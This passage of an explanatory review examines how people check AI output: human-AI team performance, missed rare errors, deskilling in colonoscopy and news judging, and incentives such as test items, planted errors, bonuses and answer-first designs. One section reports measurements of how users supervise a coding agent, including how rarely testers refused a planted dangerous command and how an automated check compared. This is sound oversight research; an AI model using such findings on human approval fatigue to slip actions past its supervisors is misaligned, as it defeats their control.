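| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks where people choose between options, as they do in most annotation. Tasks that involved creating something showed a small average gain, which could be due to chance.

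Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, which would explain the last two rows. Simply compromising between their own view and the AI's would not, because the combination would then do worse than the better of the two in both cases. They cite a study that gave people an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

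In over 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Routing avoids this arrangement on most items. In the fact-checking study, it also gave people the sentences they judged better than the AI did, and the analysis found gains from combining people and AI when the people were better at the task. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, too few to show whether doing so generally helps.

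Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference on average. This average can mislead because, as the fact-checking results show, the same explanation can help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong.

### Mistakes that become rare

An annotator who checks every label from an accurate AI model will seldom come across an error, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a visual search task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

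In the earlier checking model, annotators stop checking because it isn't worth the effort. Here they still look, but they need stronger evidence before they report a target, and they give up sooner if they don't find one. The two problems can occur together, and both get worse as the machine improves.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as stubborn and says it affects radiologists and airport security staff. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), researchers slipped extra mammograms into the normal work of a practice with 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed more cancers there than six of them did in a laboratory test where cancer was common.

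If Wolfe's figures also applied to annotators checking 1,000 machine labels, the annotators would miss 35 errors when 500 labels were wrong (7%) and three when 10 were wrong (30%). The more accurate machine would still produce far cleaner data, but annotators would catch a smaller share of its mistakes, so an hour of checking would correct fewer errors than one would expect from the machine's error rate alone.

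Adding annotators may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting fails here because most people make the same mistake, as with the errors of definition in the emissions figures.

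The researchers also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Annotators saw unlabelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells, mixed with gold-labelled images that gave them feedback. When the researchers raised the share of feedback images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, annotators missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Annotators were therefore responding to how often they saw cancerous cells across the whole task, not just in the images that needed labels.

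Routing should reduce this problem, because the machine is wrong more often on the items it sends to people. In the fact-checking study, it was wrong on 40% of those sentences, compared with 12% of all sentences. But routing can also send people a disproportionate share of one kind of item. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three routing methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of two classes made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods sent people roughly 10% of all the X-rays, they sent 38% to 48% of the X-rays in the rarer class.

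In a test of how such a mix affects people, 226 participants classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than participants who saw a more even mix, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Wolfe's result.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect some variety, so they start to doubt correct answers when the same one keeps coming up. A student who has marked C five times in a row on a multiple-choice test may feel the same doubt. The evidence for this explanation is tentative because it comes from exploratory analyses. The explanation is compatible with the blood-cell experiment, because the researchers had told the participating students what share of the cells was cancerous. People may expect to see a rare class more often than it occurs unless they know it is rare, in which case they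 may be less inclined to choose it.

### Does working with AI build skill or erode it?

Routing and checking both depend on people keeping skills they may use less often. The best-known evidence that such skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews research on AI and medical reasoning and finds only one study with direct evidence of lost skill.

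In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before or the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% of those after.

The study did not assign patients or doctors at random. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer adenomas in the remaining patients even if their skill had not declined. Seasonal differences could also explain the result.

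A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect by giving doctors the AI and then taking it away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
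|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later results without it, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start, so they had neither lost nor gained skill. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The margin of error for their results runs from about 23% to 31%, so a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. The trial also wasn't randomised, since every doctor went through the three phases in the same order.

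Judging whether news is real is closer to annotation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

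| Unaided judgements | Change in accuracy from first session to last |
|---|---|
| Before that day's conversation with the chatbot | −6.8 points |
| After it | −15.3 points |

The smaller fall has received less attention, but it is the better measure of lasting skill, and it could easily be due to chance. If people had forgotten how to spot fake news, they should have done much worse at the start of the last session as well as at the end. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the difference between the two falls. The final part of the later sessions also had six items instead of four. No group did the sessions without a chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have got worse anyway.

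The participants also had little chance to learn when to distrust the chatbot, because the researchers had removed the six items it misclassified. The larger fall came almost entirely from participants failing to recognise fake items.

The DeepMind raters, by contrast, got better. They had spent hours checking sentences, many of them without AI, and even those with the fullest help had to judge every sentence. The news participants made only eight to ten unaided judgements in each session. This difference in practice could explain the opposite results, but neither study compared people who had practised with AI to others who had practised as much without it. The raters' improvement shows that people can get better at a task while AI is part of the work, but it doesn't show that AI caused the improvement.

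### Approving an agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents have a similar task, but they approve or stop actions instead of checking labels. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions.

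| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which all actions are approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the figures as people changing strategy, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. People who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one.

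The increase in interruptions is limited evidence of careful supervision. Users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, and another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which give them more opportunities to interrupt in each turn. These figures don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users caught.

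A later experiment measured that directly for people who approve one action at a time. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

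The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was testing a feature of its own product. But one would expect such a decline over a session when a single dangerous command follows dozens of harmless ones.

According to the published counts, the testers would also have added little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the dangerous commands that it blocked. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

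People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some rejected plans may contain no mistakes, because users can reject a plan when they prefer a different approach.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The agent can still ask users about an action the check has blocked, and users go back to approving individual actions after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This resembles routing, since people see fewer requests and a larger share of them should deserve attention. The experiment tested people under the old arrangement, so the 13.6% result may underestimate how well people would judge the requests that remain.

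## What keeps annotators checking?

Annotators have little reason to check suggested labels that are usually right. Employers can give them a reason by testing them, planting errors among the suggestions or paying for accuracy. They can also ask annotators for their own answer before showing the machine's. All of these methods help under some conditions, but several can also reward copying or make annotators reject correct labels.

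### Test items with known answers

An employer can hide test items, for which it already has gold labels, among ordinary items and pay a bonus to annotators who get enough test items right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this arrangement with a principal-agent model, in which one party hires another and can't see how hard the other works.

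1. The company announces a basic wage, a bonus and a pass mark.
2. The annotator chooses how much care to take. In one version of the model, they judge some share of the items properly and toss a coin for the rest.
3. The company estimates that level of care from the annotator's answers to n test items.
4. The annotator gets the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.

More test items make the estimate more precise, but an annotator who is safely above the pass mark can relax a little and still be almost certain of the bonus. To prevent this, the company has to raise the pass mark close to the standard it wants, so even annotators who meet that standard sometimes fail. Liu and colleagues prove that their chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. It would shrink exponentially if annotators always worked equally hard.

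Suppose the company wants 90% accuracy on the test items and offers a $10 bonus, and each extra percentage point of accuracy takes effort that the annotator values at 20 cents. A bell-curve approximation gives these results.

| Test items | Pass mark that keeps the annotator at 90% | Chance that this annotator fails | Chance of failing a fixed mark of 80.7%, if effort never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
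| 25 | 80.7% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 84.2% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 86.6% | 1.1% | Almost zero |

In the model, annotators dislike risk, so the company has to pay them more if they might fail through bad luck. If they cared only about their average pay, a single test item would be enough.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the model that test items need answers that are beyond doubt, because if careful people split evenly on a pair, someone who clicks at random does as well as someone who thinks. Test items also need to look like ordinary items, or annotators will save their effort for the tests. The researchers suggest selecting the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain, then having experts review them. A few dozen to a hundred test items is a sensible number, since annotators can work together to identify them if there are only a few.

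In one experiment, 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer of two chatbot answers for nine questions. Two of the questions were test items. Half of the participants saw these two in their normal form, and the other half saw them with an added instruction to pick a particular answer.

| | Accuracy on the other seven questions, if they passed both tests | If they failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
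| Normal test items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The normal items separated better annotators from worse ones by 11 points instead of 7. That is weak evidence for a difference, because each person answered only seven other questions and one mistake changes a score by 14 points. The experiment also had no group without test items or a bonus, so we can't tell whether either made anyone more careful.

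Another problem with choosing test items by a reward model's certainty is that items easy for one model are probably easy for others too. An annotator who pastes every item into a chatbot would therefore likely pass. Such tests can catch random clicking but are poor at detecting answers copied from a chatbot.

### Planting wrong suggestions

Test items are also less useful when annotators see suggested labels, because copying an accurate machine's labels earns a high score. The employer can solve this by showing a wrong suggestion on some items and checking whether annotators change it.

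In the earlier checking model, annotators stop checking once the machine is about 77% accurate. If it is 80% accurate and the employer plants wrong suggestions on 5% of the items, only 76% of the suggestions annotators see are right, so they start checking again at the old rate of 10 cents per correct label. Out of 100 items, they correctly label 83.6 of the 95 without planted suggestions, compared with 80 out of 100 before. At 25 cents each, the extra correct labels are worth 90 cents to the employer, while the wage bill rises by 66 cents. Raising pay to get the same checking cost $3 and brought in $2.

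With a 90% accurate machine, the employer would have to plant errors on about 15% of items, or plant them on 5% and pay 29 cents for each one caught. That is still much cheaper than paying 67 cents for every correct label. If the machine is more than 92% accurate, checking in this model does more harm than good, so planted errors would make the final labels worse unless the employer had each change reviewed.

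Airports have used planted errors for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets immediate feedback. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of the planted images. About 34% looked wrong in some way. Some objects seemed to pass through others, and some were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

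Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. If they caught some by noticing that the image looked fake, they would probably catch fewer real threats. Annotators could likewise learn to spot planted suggestions that no model would make. Planting errors that imitate a model's real mistakes, as in the emissions experiment, would reduce this problem.

Planted errors can also help by making errors seem more common. In one experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and gave feedback afterwards. False alarms remained rare. When students had to look for either of two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Planted misspellings would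 therefore probably help annotators find misspellings, but do little to help them find the errors of definition that they are more likely to miss.

Other experiments found more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same number of readings. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image and used the saved readings for images with planted targets. In the more realistic experiment, which used simulated tumours, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms. People became more willing to report a tumour without clearly getting better at recognising one. Only 14 people did the initial readings, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Chen and Howe also describe studies in which short bursts of frequent targets made professional baggage screeners and cervical-cancer screeners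 better at telling targets from other things.

More false alarms would be costly in annotation, where they become overcorrections and do the most harm when the machine is accurate.

### When does extra pay improve the labels?

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted in an article. The base pay was 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar, and others received the extra dollar without having to earn it.

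| Offer | Mistakes found, compared with the ordinary 50 cents | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | – | $0.50 |
| 50 cents, plus $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found | 1.3 more | $0.97 |
| 50 cents, plus $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| 50 cents, guaranteed after finding one mistake | 1.5 fewer | $0.50 |

An unconditional dollar worked as well as a bonus for accuracy. Ho and colleagues suggest this is because workers already treat ordinary pay as conditional, since an employer can reject bad work and damage their record. A larger payment gives them more to lose. The last row supports this explanation, since workers found fewer mistakes once they knew their pay was safe.

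The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, but a $1 bonus helped whether workers had to find 25% or 75% of what others found. Requiring 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Bonuses also improved accuracy when workers had to spot differences between pictures. They barely helped with transcribing handwriting and didn't help with transcribing recordings of people with strong accents. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that bonuses help when extra effort can improve the work. Workers who took longer found more spelling mistakes and more differences, but taking longer was not linked to better transcription. Handwriting accuracy was already 95%, leaving little room for improvement. Accuracy on the recordings was only 75%, but trying harder apparently didn't help workers make out words they couldn't understand.

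Several earlier studies had found that pay made no difference to quality, and their designs may explain why. One offered a bonus of only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Another compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a 1-cent task but had no group without a bonus, so even the smallest bonus may already have produced most of the possible improvement. The bonus that had no effect in the emissions experiment was also small.

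Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better work. If annotators see suggested labels, an employer should make this comparison only on items where the suggestion is wrong. When the suggestion is right, someone who accepts it instantly is also right, so careful work would look useless.

Even a large bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. If annotators earn it by matching other people's answers, as in the proofreading task, they can all earn it by accepting the same suggestions. Peer prediction methods that account for the machine's labels reduce this problem. Paying annotators to find planted errors also helps, because copying earns nothing on those items. The employer could pay most for finding the kinds of error that matter most. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards varied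 between targets than when all targets earned the same, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

### Answering before seeing the machine's label

Pay and tests change what annotators gain from checking. Another approach is to make them think about the item before they can accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

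Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, press a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
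| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong suggestions, but they did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people also seem to have rejected more correct suggestions. With a more accurate AI, that loss could outweigh the gain.

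The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. People found these designs more complex than getting the suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking got both choices right 11% of the time with a forcing design, up from 2%. The rate for other people rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

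Having annotators answer before they see the machine's label also gives the employer an independent label, which waiting does not. But annotators who know that the machine's label is coming may rush their first answer, so the employer should score that answer too.

*WhoSaidIt*, the project on clues about speakers, used this order to avoid anchoring but had no comparison group to test whether it worked. The expert who reviewed disagreements between the annotator and a model kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

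This procedure kept the model's answer to an item from influencing the annotator's judgement of it, but the model had already influenced the instructions. The Duolingo team had used GPT-4o to find patterns in earlier labels, and experts turned those patterns into the guidelines that annotators followed. If a pattern was misleading, annotators and models using the same guidelines could make the same mistake without seeing each other's labels.

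The main drawback of working without suggestions is that it takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for 24 emotions and other reactions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. Agreement, both between the annotators and with the model, was between 70% and 80%. When the annotators worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The team therefore went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

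The small fall in agreement suggests that the model's labels had little influence on these two people. But they had already checked the model's work, so they may still have been following its way of labelling in the second round. Agreement also can't show which labels were more accurate.

A developer can combine assisted and unaided labelling in one dataset. If unaided labelling takes 50% longer than assisted labelling, using it for a random 10% of items adds only 5% to the total time. That sample would show how often people disagree with the machine when they haven't seen its answer. It could also supply the independent labels needed to correct a statistic based on machine labels.

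### Reviewing how often people follow the machine

An employer who suspects annotators of copying might check how often they accept the AI's answers and tell them about the checks. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested the effect of such a review on 220 people from Prolific. Participants sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". After each choice, they saw an AI's answer, which they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. Their $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer for one randomly chosen image was correct.

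Every participant had a short video call at the end to find out whether they had won. Half also knew that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that rate with the average participant's.

| | Ordinary call | Call that reviewed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed | 78.7% | 71.8% |
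| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

Although the review couldn't affect their pay, it made people switch to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often across all the images, and made them right 2.7 points less often. Almog calculates that they rejected advice that was 85% accurate and kept their own answers, which were about 25% accurate.

The exchange was probably even worse than that. The AI was less accurate on images where it disagreed with the participant. The published figures suggest it was right on about three-quarters of those images, which would mean the answers people kept were right only about 15% of the time.

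Participants who expected a review didn't spend significantly longer on either stage of the task, so there was no sign that they worked harder. Thinking for longer probably wouldn't have helped much with these images. More people in the reviewed group said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 compared with 27), which supports the explanation that they worried about how they would look. An exploratory analysis found the effect mainly among participants from ethnic minorities, but the groups were small.

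Observing people can work better when they don't think that using the machine will make them look bad. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment in which filming people as they searched for targets improved their detection overall, although they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. An employer would therefore do better to review how many planted errors annotators caught than how many suggestions they accepted.

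### Matching the remedy to the problem

An employer can also show annotators the machine's evidence without its label. The table covers arrangements where annotators still compare their answers with the machine's, or where the employer measures or pays for their work.

| Remedy | Low effort | Over-reliance | Lost independence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test items | Helps if annotators can't recognise them | Little help if the suggestions on them are right | No help, because copying an accurate machine passes | Slow gains from adding more items |
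| Planted wrong suggestions | Helps if catching them pays | Helps with errors like the planted ones | Limited help, because annotators still see suggestions | More overcorrection |
| Pay for accuracy | Helps if the bonus is large and effort improves the work | Helps only if pay depends on items the machine gets wrong | No help, and can reward copying | Expensive when the machine is accurate |
| Answering first | Helps if the first answer is scored | Partly helps | Helps if the employer keeps the first answer | Takes longer, and people may reject good advice |
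| Unaided labels for a random sample | No direct effect | Prevents it on those items, unless annotators consult a chatbot | Helps on those items, with the same exception | About 50% more time per item in one small test |
| Reviewing how often people follow the machine | No sign of help | Reduces reliance on right and wrong advice alike | People keep more of their own answers, but these may be poor | Lower accuracy |
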